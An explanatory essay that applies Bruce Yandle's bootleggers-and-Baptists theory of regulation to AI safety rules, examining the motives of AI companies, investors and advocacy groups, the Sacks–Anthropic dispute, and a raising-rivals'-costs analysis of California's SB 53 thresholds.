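# Bootleggers and Baptists Coalitions in AI Safety Regulation

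## Where the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory came from and what it claims

"Bootleggers and Baptists" is a theory about why governments adopt certain regulations and why those regulations last. The American economist Bruce Yandle named it in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*. According to the theory, durable rules tend to have support from both people who want them on moral or public-interest grounds, whom Yandle called Baptists, and parties who expect to profit from them, whom he called bootleggers. The names come from fights over Sunday liquor sales, where a ban benefited both churches and illegal liquor sellers. In the wider theory, the terms don't imply religion or crime. An alliance of the two groups, planned or not, is a mixed coalition.

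Economists have applied the theory to clean-air rules, tobacco, health insurance and much else. It could also apply to AI safety rules, because their supporters include leading AI companies, national-security agencies and campaigners who fear severe harm from AI.

### What each party gets from a Sunday ban

When a city council bans liquor sales on Sundays, church members who think it wrong to drink on the Sabbath get the bar and liquor store closures they campaigned for. The bootlegger, who sells untaxed liquor all week, loses his legal competitors for a day, and drinkers who would have gone to a bar buy from him instead. The politician benefits from both groups. In the economist Russ Roberts's telling, reproduced on Econlib, he speaks in public of his devotion to morality, privately takes the bootleggers' money, and never has to defend the ban as a favour to them. Yandle observed that even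 the officials who enforce the ban are content, because it is easy to administer.

The ban is harder to defend with only one of these groups behind it. If only the churches want it, it has a good argument but very little money behind it, and bar owners who want it repealed can offer council members campaign funds that the churches cannot. If only the bootleggers want it, someone has to argue publicly for a law that enriches criminals. When both groups support the ban, opponents have to outspend the bootleggers and also rebut the churches' argument.

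Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) made durability the core of the theory and added two points about how the two groups fit together. First, bootleggers care about a rule's details, while the broad principle may matter most to Baptists. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday *sales* but would not support a ban on Sunday *drinking*, as a Baptist might, because he would lose his customers. Second, bootleggers can rely on Baptists to watch for violations. A man who sells moonshine is badly placed to report a bar that serves through the back door, but a congregation will report it without being paid.

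The 1983 article explained why such rules are hard to remove. A regulation emerges from a hard political struggle, and the people who fought for it will defend it. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, drew on her own years in government and likewise reported that mixed coalitions often resist the repeal of a particular rule, even though companies generally favour less regulation. Yandle did not think the rules were permanent, because new technology, population shifts, unexpected changes in the price of energy or labour, and better public information can all leave the beneficiaries with less to defend. His example was AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Microwave and satellite links opened markets that regulation barred the company from entering, and those markets became more attractive than its protected business.

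### How Yandle reached the idea

*The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (Boudreaux and Meiners, 2020) includes a tribute by Yandle's former colleague Richard McKenzie, who traced the story to Yandle's youth in Georgia. People there commonly talked about how bootleggers in the woods supported the churches' campaigns against legal alcohol. Yandle encountered the puzzle in his professional work later, after he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a body under the US president, in 1976. There he reviewed regulations proposed by several federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency.

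He arrived with a list of rules he thought were needlessly expensive. For example, petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less. Like many academic economists, he assumed that regulators made such mistakes because nobody had taught them economics, and he was ready to do so. When he talked to them, he found that many already knew a good deal of economics. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

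By his own account, Yandle went back to his university confused, and he changed two assumptions. He had supposed that regulators try to minimise the cost of regulation to society, but now supposed that they minimise the costs to themselves, which include making mistakes, enforcing rules and angering legislators who have factories in their districts. On this view, a uniform rule for every smokestack can make sense to a regulator even though it looks wasteful to outsiders. He also concluded that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses. A carefully drafted rule can provide all of this protection while the public sees only the rule's public-interest purpose.

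### What it added to older theories

Yandle wrote that the idea was not new, and in 1999 he placed it at the end of a line of theories. Public-interest theory explains regulation as government's attempt to correct market failures for everyone's benefit. Capture theory, which replaced it, explains regulation by regulatory capture, in which a law or regulator is steered toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. In 1971 George Stigler proposed an economic theory to predict which of the many groups trying to capture a regulator at once would succeed. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that no group gets everything, because regulators have to balance the demands on them and so serve at least part of the public interest. Yandle described his own contribution, which concerns how special interests get their way, as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. He argued that moral argument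 and campaign money each fail alone, so special interests need public-interest arguments to succeed.

Later economists tried to explain why moral arguments would be valuable to a business. They started from rent-seeking, which means spending effort to gain income through government favour instead of through better or cheaper products. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, argued that undisguised rent-seeking risks public anger as well as wasted lobbying money. They cited Amazon, which secured about $3 billion in subsidies for a second headquarters in New York City and then cancelled the plan after a local backlash. A respectable cause lowers the risk of public anger, which makes it worth money to a business.

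*The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* (Shogren, 1990) examines whether bootleggers gain by funding Baptists. A business that wants a rule can spend its next dollar on its own lobbyist or give it to a group that wants the same rule for better reasons. If the group's advocacy makes the rule easier for politicians to support, some of the money should go to the group. In Shogren's mathematical model, the best subsidy for the bootleggers is greater than zero except under a certain set of conditions. Shogren also concluded that once the money flows through the Baptists, an outsider can hardly separate rent-seeking from public-interest work, and existing estimates of rent-seeking may be too low. The model describes only an incentive, and finding out whether a particular advocacy group has taken such money would require checking its accounts.

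### Four forms of the coalition

In 2014 Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith, also an economist, published a book-length version, *Bootleggers & Baptists*. It distinguishes four ways the two sides can interact, which differ mostly in how much contact the sides have.

In the *covert* form, a business uses the Baptists' moral language itself, so no actual Baptists are needed. Sloboda's 2017 review, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gives the example of an industry that asks for import restrictions on the grounds that they protect consumers from shoddy foreign goods. In the *noncooperative* form, both sides pursue the same rule separately. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl, in the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, describes a case from Sharp County, Arkansas, where alcohol sales were illegal. In 2008, churches and out-of-county liquor stores set up separate committees to keep the ban, and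 a member of the church group insisted that taking alcohol money had always been out of the question.

In the *cooperative* form, bootleggers support Baptists directly. A pastor in Jacksonville, Arkansas, came close to this when he openly accepted liquor stores' help against a legalisation drive and said that he and the stores had been honest with each other. In the *coordinated* form, a political leader assembles the coalition. Sloboda's example is President Clinton, who brought the housing industry and home-ownership activists together to press for changes in lending standards.

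Sources draw the boundaries between the four forms differently. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses* treats the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, as a coordinated case, with President Obama reshaping the bill to win industry support. Sloboda classifies the same law as cooperative. Accounts of the noncooperative form also differ. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) describes the two groups working separately for one goal, while Sloboda describes a split inside one group, as when firms with new technology side with activists against firms with old technology. Assigning a real coalition to one of the four forms requires evidence of who spoke to whom and who paid whom.

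### Three claims that people run together

Calling a rule a bootleggers-and-Baptists rule can mean that the coalition explains why the rule passed, that the rule is worse than some available alternative, or that its advocates are insincere. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Yandle asserts that mixed coalitions explain why rules pass and last. Without either of the two groups, the rule would have failed or been abandoned later. This can be true even of an excellent rule because, on Peltzman's view, which Yandle accepted, a regulator who balances competing demands will serve the public to some degree.

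Yandle also often argues that the resulting rule is a bad one, as he does in the smokestack example and in his later accounts of power-plant scrubbers, the northern spotted owl and the Kyoto climate protocol. Smith and Yandle go further and hold that such coalitions cause a deadweight loss, a loss to society that benefits no one. But the existence of a coalition does not establish either claim. A critic of the Sunday ban has to compare it with an alternative, such as a special tax on Sunday sales, and choose a measure for the comparison. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites a study by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel, who found that states that repealed their Sunday bans saw little change in fatal road accidents. This is evidence against the bans as a road-safety measure, but they still gave churchgoers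 who wanted the Sabbath kept what they wanted.

The moral advocates in the theory can be sincere. Boudreaux and Meiners say the combination is often unintentional, and in their summary of research on tobacco and e-cigarettes, the anti-smoking Baptists sincerely dislike the companies they end up helping. Smith and Yandle recommend exposing bootleggers and embarrassing the Baptists who support them, which can only work if those Baptists are sincere. The exception is the covert form, in which the business itself uses the moral language, though even there motives may be mixed. Smith and Yandle conclude that everyone is "a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist," according to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*.

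### How well the theory stands up

The theory can be made to fit almost any law after the fact. Nearly every regulation raises somebody's income and has a defender with a moral argument, so an analyst who looks for the pair will find it. Yandle remarked in 1999 that once one knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere. He thought this was to be expected, but a sceptic will find it worrying. The later refinements make the problem worse. The covert form includes laws that no organised moral group supported, and Shogren's result allows a believer to treat missing evidence of bootlegger money as a sign of good concealment. Such evidence is hard to find even for the founding story. The Center for Growth and Opportunity quotes the writer Daniel Okrent, who called bootleggers and clergy implicit allies under Prohibition but conceded that nobody is likely to find a cancelled campaign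 cheque signed "Alphonse Capone."

Systematic tests of the theory are scarce. Horpedahl's work on Arkansas is probably the most useful, because the law there required committees to disclose their finances. Arkansas lets counties ban alcohol sales by local vote, and liquor stores just across the county line profit from these bans. The Los Angeles Times' *A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas* (2014) profiled one such store owner, Mary Jackson of Possum Grape, who feared new competition if the bans ended. To force a vote, supporters of legalisation need signatures from 38% of registered voters. Turnout rarely exceeds 50%, so a petition that qualifies almost always wins. The effective way to stop one is to challenge the signatures in court, which costs money.

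Petitioners in Sharp County, Arkansas, tried twice to legalise alcohol sales. In 2008 the opposing church committee raised about $18,000 and the opposing liquor-store committee about $56,000. The two committees spent 94.5% of the total on legal fees, and the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot. In 2012 the liquor stores did not take part. The churches raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising and none on lawyers, and lost. Other counties show a similar pattern. Eleven counties legalised sales between 2006 and 2020, and in ten of them the liquor stores had formed no opposing committee or had raised very little. Almost all the counties where petitions failed in 2014 and 2016 had an identifiable liquor-store group.

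This is much better evidence than an anecdote, since the state and its election law stay the same while the coalition varies. The evidence that money mattered is clearer than the evidence that both halves of the coalition were necessary. Testing the second claim would require a county where the liquor stores fought without any religious opposition, and Horpedahl describes none. The stores may also have spent only where they expected to win, and Horpedahl cannot say why they stayed out of the second Sharp County fight. The results fit the view in the Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* that bootleggers acting alone will probably do better than Baptists acting alone.

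Saline County, the eleventh, is the exception. A well-funded liquor-store group spent $157,500 there in 2014 and lost to a legalisation campaign that had more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart. Businesses can fund campaigns to remove a rule as well as campaigns to keep it.

McLaughlin and colleagues tested the theory statistically on a much larger scale. They matched federal regulations affecting 29 industries from 1998 to 2012 with each industry's lobbying and campaign contributions. They split the regulations by agency into economic ones, which govern matters such as prices and market entry, and social ones, which govern health, safety and the environment. They reasoned that if moral cover makes rent-seeking safer, social regulation should respond more strongly to political spending. As they expected, an extra 1% growth in an industry's cumulative lobbying was associated with about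 0.2% more social regulation, relative to economic regulation. For campaign contributions, the gap was about 0.04% to 0.05%.

One reason for caution is that part of the lobbying gap arises because lobbying was associated with *less* economic regulation. Based on the paper's coefficients, the net association between lobbying and social regulation is between 0.04% and 0.13%. The three economists, one of whom is Yandle's coauthor Smith, accept that causation may run backwards, with industries lobbying because new rules threaten them. They reply that the correlation supports their argument about risk either way. That may be true, but they have no data on Baptists and use an agency's classification as "social" to stand in for moral cover, so they never observe a coalition.

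In *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, the economist Dwight Lee raises a different objection, that some laws seem to have no coalition behind them. Smith and Yandle had written that moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries are "like a sailboat without a breeze." Lee's counterexample is the law against price gouging after natural disasters. Local merchants might welcome a rule that keeps outside sellers away, but the same rule holds down their own prices. No organised moral group is needed either, because politicians know that voters detest price gougers. Lee also notes that moral groups campaigned on both sides of the Affordable Care Act. Support from Baptists, like money, does not by itself predict which side will win.

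A claim that a mixed coalition explains a particular rule is worth making only if something could count against it. Given how Yandle set the theory up, and where Horpedahl and Lee found it strained, these findings would:

- No party gains from the rule at its competitors' expense, or the parties that stood to gain opposed it or stayed out of the fight.
- The supposed bootleggers went on supporting the rule after amendments removed the details that favoured them.
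- They came round only when passage already looked certain, and used their influence to limit the damage to themselves.
- Comparable places adopted the same rule, and kept it, with only moral support or only commercial support.
- One set of supporters later withdrew or changed sides, and the rule survived a serious attempt at repeal.

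## Identifying the moral advocates and the commercial beneficiaries in AI

Writers who have applied Yandle's theory to AI safety rules mostly cast people who fear catastrophe from AI as the Baptists and the companies that build the leading models as the bootleggers. They disagree about whether the Baptists are sincere and whether one person can be both. Most of them also oppose the rules, and some would profit if the rules failed, so the theory has to apply to these writers too.

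### Who the critics say fills each part

The best-known account of who fills these roles in AI is *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity's existence. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he believes the big banks did with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger, though this does not show that the law caused their growth.

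Andreessen also suggests that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers because they draw a salary or a grant for raising alarm about AI, but this stretches the term too far. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, which removes his competitors. A university researcher who studies AI risk may benefit from public alarm, but she would earn nothing from a licensing law that kept start-ups out of the market. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models for danger, is a better candidate, since a testing requirement would bring it customers. If a salary were enough, the category would also include everyone paid to argue against regulation. The scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links offered as evidence of paid alarm and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits of AI as well as dangers.

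Andreessen concedes that he has to answer people's arguments, not just attack their motives. He then argues, among other things, that AI has no goals of its own and that predictions of catastrophe cannot be tested. Whether those claims are true does not depend on who the bootleggers are.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle himself found both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and withdraw the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Yandle treated Altman's appeal to protect a people and its way of life as the Baptist element, and allowed that it might be altruistic. He saw the bootlegger element in the advantage OpenAI would gain by helping to set standards for everyone else. He also cited Microsoft, whose president compared an AI licence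 to a driving licence, and Google, whose chief executive called AI too important not to regulate.

Yandle also thinks AI will change how mixed coalitions work. In the twentieth century, these coalitions typically produced a fixed rule after long studies and hearings. He expects AI governance to be a permanent process instead, in which companies, citizen groups, scientists and officials keep meeting, and he cites the European Union's AI Act as an example. Regulators' "sandboxes", where companies test new products under supervision, could let each company learn what its competitors are developing. Yandle fears the companies would then behave like a cartel.

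His evidence for a coalition is weaker than his account of Altman. Microsoft and Google had supported regulation in general terms, and Google's statement would fit almost any law. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The other companies may have thought that a disclosure law would do little to protect them from competitors. Whatever their reasons, a company that asked for licensing in 2023 was not necessarily a bootlegger for a different bill two years later.

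The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a milder version of the bootleggers and Baptists argument in 2026. The institute accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns. But it argues that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied directly, because the costs of the rules fall hardest on small firms and newcomers.

R Street gives two reasons why AI companies would want such rules. Some expect harsher regulation if they stay out of the process. Others, which R Street considers the more important group, face intense competition and could gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs more than their own. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

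However, a company that accepts a mild rule to avoid a harsh one is limiting damage, which counts against calling it a bootlegger. Competition gives companies a motive to raise rivals' costs, but also a reason to oppose any rule that raises their own. R Street names no company that has shaped a particular AI rule in this way. It also does not compare actual rules, which it would have to do to show that the result is the same with or without sincere advocates.

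### Why AI may be prone to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because of rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. Rapid innovation makes rules outdated, and each revision gives companies another chance to influence them. Officials who know less than developers about how a model works have to rely on the developers' account. Concentrated resources let a few companies pay for more experts and lobbyists than anyone else can.

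Metcalf concludes that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and argues for caution. He also reviews and criticises several proposals for reducing the danger. His conclusion concerns a risk, so it does not show that companies have captured any particular rule. His definition of capture requires that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves *unjustly*, so a company can profit from a good rule without having captured it.

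The same conditions can help companies that want no rules at all. A developer that knows more than the regulator can exaggerate the cost of a test as easily as it can design the test to suit itself.

### The dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

The accusation became a public quarrel in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

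Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* had made a similar charge. It criticised Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for opposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that the head of an established company deserves scepticism whenever he asks for more regulation.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them. He added that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller developers and would have preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

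The argument about customers addresses only part of the charge. Start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models pay Anthropic, but those that train their own models compete with it, so Anthropic could welcome more customers and still prefer fewer rivals.

Sacks's claim about the states is also weak. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opposition to the moratorium from left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and right-wing populists. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Anthropic also opposed it, but one company can hardly have been the main cause of such broad opposition.

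The accusation became better supported in June 2026, when Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for rigorous testing of the most capable ("frontier") models and for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. This is much closer to Altman's licensing proposal than to SB 53. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* objected that only rich companies could afford the tests.

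The argument resumed in August on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that an Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the remark himself. The quotation is second-hand and the company denies it, so it is poor evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

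Amodei answered the wider charge by writing that regulation could either concentrate power or spread it, depending on what it required. He compared good institutions to courts, which can look elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate power and attributed this to the computing resources it needs. He thought open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, help only somewhat, because they shift power toward whoever owns the most chips.

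Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China, which would not accept the same limits. Both men consider frontier AI powerful, but Sacks sees that as a reason not to centralise it, and Amodei as a reason not to distribute it.

Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. San Francisco has food-safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks the public is better off with the rules even though large chains probably find them easier to follow. His comparison shows that a rule can favour big companies and still be worth having, but it is less reassuring about competition. A city with thousands of restaurants can lose several hundred and still have plenty of choice. If only five or six companies compete at the frontier of AI, losing two would matter a great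 deal.

Some people who want regulation also make the accusation of capture. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The coalition against regulation

A federal ban on state AI laws is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Such a ban is itself a law, so Yandle's theory applies directly to its supporters, who include people with moral arguments and companies that would save money.

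Their moral case rests on innovation, liberty and competition with China. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation because he expects it to improve medicine, education and many other fields. He warns that rules on AI output would become censorship, and he considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. Sacks likewise argues that a patchwork of state laws could cause the United States to lose its lead.

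Some people who make these arguments have no obvious financial stake in AI. Yandle is an academic economist with a post at the free-market Mercatus Center, according to Reason's *Bruce Yandle*. He and others who oppose regulation on principle are the Baptists of this coalition.

The bootleggers in the coalition against AI regulation are investors, chip sellers and large developers. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, funds AI companies, whose value would fall if new rules delayed their products. Chip sellers earn more when developers build quickly and when governments let them export freely. Without new rules, large developers avoid the cost of required tests and delays to new models. Woolf reports that in August 2025 Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were among those who pledged $200 million to two political committees that would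 oppose AI-sceptical politicians. Brockman's pledge put him on the opposite side from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had earlier called for licensing.

R Street's preferred alternative also has commercial beneficiaries. It would leave more of AI governance to insurers, voluntary standards bodies and other private organisations that compete for business. Insurers would gain customers, and developers could choose among the rule-makers. R Street argues that a lax rule-maker would lose credibility and money, but that would happen only if customers could tell that its standards were lax.

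*Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names the tactic of alleging "capture" to defeat a rule. The accusation helps industry because it appeals to people who distrust industry. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) treats capture as any process that makes public bodies serve corporations instead of people, which could include persuading those bodies not to act. The lab's researchers examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted their patterns of capture. This figure counts reported instances of influence and does not measure how many laws industry changed.

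Many of the people arguing about Anthropic have interests of their own. Sacks and Baker are investors. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's attack on Anthropic in October 2025, runs xAI, a competing developer. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check each man's claims, but they do not make those claims false.

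### Religious and conservative groups

In 2026 a coalition of American conservative groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future to campaign for stronger AI laws and online protection for children. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of trying to buy "regulatory and legal amnesty". Humans First, another group on the right, also called for safety rules that year.

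In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for responsible development of AI, though they did not want to slow it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the moratorium because it would have undone a state law that protected children. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals object to the idea that anything should supersede human beings, whom they believe God made in his image.

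These groups fit poorly with an account that casts technologists as the Baptists. Andreessen described the Baptists of AI as a cult centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members include researchers and engineers. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described the safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left. Neither description applies to the Heritage Foundation, and it would be strange to call the Alliance a front for AI companies when its advertising attacks them.

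The groups can be independent and still be part of a mixed coalition, because Yandle's Baptists never had to know or like the bootleggers. If a safety law did protect Anthropic from competitors, support from churches would make it easier to pass and harder to repeal. But the new groups often want different laws. A rule that protects children from harmful chatbots would place much of its cost on companies with large consumer businesses, and would do little to stop a new company from training a frontier model for scientists. The Alliance could therefore be the Baptist half of a coalition behind one AI bill and have no commercial ally behind another, so analysts have to identify the advocates and beneficiaries separately for each bill.

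### Recording each actor's reasons and interests

For each person or organisation, an analyst can record the stated reason for its position, its material interest, and what it would do if the two led to different positions. The table gives some examples, each with a situation where this would happen.

| Actor | Stated reason | Material interest | Situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier models may cause severe harm | Revenue, and a lead over competitors | A rule that slows Anthropic while competitors catch up |
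| OpenAI, in Altman's 2023 proposal | Powerful AI needs safety standards | A chance to shape the standards | A licensing agency that gives OpenAI no say in them |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Innovation, liberty and competition with China | The value of the AI companies it funds | A limit on Chinese models that those companies use |
| A chip seller | American leadership in AI | Sales at home and abroad | Export controls, or limits on selling chips to China |
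| An independent evaluator | Protecting the public from dangerous models | Fees for testing | Evidence that a free government test works as well |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Protecting children and families | Donations and political influence | A strong child-safety law that its political opponents sponsor |

A company's material interest can be difficult to identify. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products seem revolutionary and helps them raise money, but Baker complained that Amodei's warnings turned the public against AI and made business harder. If McNamee is right, a company can profit from alarm even when no rule follows, in which case it is not a bootlegger because it gains from the publicity and not from regulation.

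The best evidence for the last column is a choice the actor has already made. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. That fits its stated concern about national security, although it also denied a useful product to possible competitors. Sacks faced a similar choice in July 2026 over whether to treat Chinese open-weight models as the product of intellectual-property theft. He defended American start-ups that build on the models and said Anthropic did not want the competition, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). One might expect someone who cares about competition with China to discourage the models' use, but Sacks answered that anyone can run a published model on American computers without sending data to China. His answer is reasonable, and it also suits investors in those start-ups.

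*Reverse regulatory capture* offers another check, looking at what people said before they stood to profit. Amodei published research on the risk of AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. This is good evidence that he believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence about why he supports a particular rule now.

A company like Anthropic can be both a moral advocate and a commercial beneficiary without anyone lying. Suppose its staff believe AI is dangerous and spend $50 million a year on safety tests that no law requires, while a competitor spends $5 million. If a new law then requires both companies to spend $50 million, the competitor has to spend another $45 million and the first company spends nothing extra. The staff's belief led to the early spending, which is why the law gives their employer an advantage. The company's support for the law would look the same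 whether it came from the belief, the advantage or both.

Anthropic's support for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would be better evidence of its motives. Amodei says Anthropic favours slowing the most advanced models while leaving other developers free to catch up. Accepting such a rule while in the lead would go against its commercial interest, but the company gives up little by supporting the idea in public before a rule takes effect. Anthropic also has to satisfy its investors, who valued it at $965 billion in May 2026 and may not share the staff's beliefs. Even employees who care mainly about safety may find it easier to believe in a rule that also helps the company. For example, they could sincerely want mandatory testing but unconsciously prefer the tests Anthropic already runs.

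## Working out which companies gain from a safety rule

A company's reasons for backing a rule are hard to prove, but an analyst can estimate whether the rule would make it money. Showing that small companies would find the rule expensive isn't enough, because a rule can ruin start-ups without helping an incumbent they never competed with. A rule can also help an incumbent even if it raises the incumbent's own costs.

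### How a costly rule can raise profits

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways for a dominant company to beat its competitors. Cutting its prices below cost makes it lose money at once, and faster than its smaller rivals do, whereas it can profit immediately from raising its rivals' costs, because a rival with higher costs sells less even if it stays in business. They gave the example of a compulsory product standard, which might shut out rivals and cost the dominant company almost nothing. They also noted that companies sometimes enter politics to get costly regulations imposed on their rivals, and possibly on themselves.

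In one model, a dominant company competes with many small ones. When a rule raises the small companies' costs, they supply less, and the dominant company can charge more for the amount it already sells. It gains if the rule raises that price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost.

How far the price rises depends on the market. Let *s* be the small companies' market share multiplied by the elasticity of their supply (how many per cent more they would sell if the price rose by 1%). Let *d* be the elasticity of demand (how many per cent less customers would buy). Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Then:

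price rise = increase in the small companies' marginal cost × *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Suppose the small companies have 40% of the market, with a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1. Then *s* is 0.8, and a rule that adds $1 to their marginal cost lets the dominant company charge about 44 cents more. That company gains if its own average cost rises by less than 44 cents. If customers were more sensitive to price, with a demand elasticity of 4, the price would rise by only 17 cents.

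Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety rule is probably fixed. A safety plan costs about the same to write whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so the plan adds almost nothing to the cost of serving one more customer. A fixed cost helps an incumbent mainly by driving out or keeping out competitors, and only if those competitors would have held prices down.

A company that supports a rule may point out that it will have to pay too, but this doesn't prove that it won't profit. Salop and Scheffman showed that when barriers keep newcomers out, a cost increase that falls equally on every company can raise the industry's profits, provided marginal costs rise by more than average costs and customers keep buying.

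The model covers only companies and their customers. If a rule raises costs and prices without making anyone want the product more, those two groups are worse off in total. But an AI catastrophe could also harm people who never use AI, and the model leaves out the benefit of protecting them, so a rule that looks wasteful in the model could still be worth having.

### A $5 million rule and three companies

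Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. The figure is invented, and so are two of the three companies below. The third is Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August 2026, according to Kahn's summary of a Bloomberg story.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, companies below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
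| $65 billion | about 0.008% | about 0.008% |
| $600 million | about 0.8% | about 0.8% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |

The smallest company, which earns $20 million, might well give up without an exemption. If it is exempt, it pays nothing, and the company earning $600 million bears the heaviest burden, about 108 times Anthropic's as a share of revenue. That company is also more likely to compete with Anthropic than the smallest one is. An exemption can therefore protect start-ups and still leave an incumbent with an advantage over its nearest challengers, although a cost of 0.8% of revenue would rarely decide who wins.

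The exemption also creates a jump in cost at the revenue threshold. A company with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays $5 million. If a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in sales to recover that cost, so a slow-growing business might prefer to stay just below the threshold. The jump would hardly matter to an AI company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose annualized revenue rose from $47 billion to $65 billion between May and August 2026.

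Assuming that compliance costs every company the same amount probably exaggerates the disadvantage of being small. MIT Sloan cites surveys in which the cost of complying with the European Union's data-protection law ranged from $1.7 million for small and midsize firms to $70 million for larger ones. Large companies have more products and staff to bring into compliance, so they spend more, even if the burden is lighter relative to their revenue.

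### The thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

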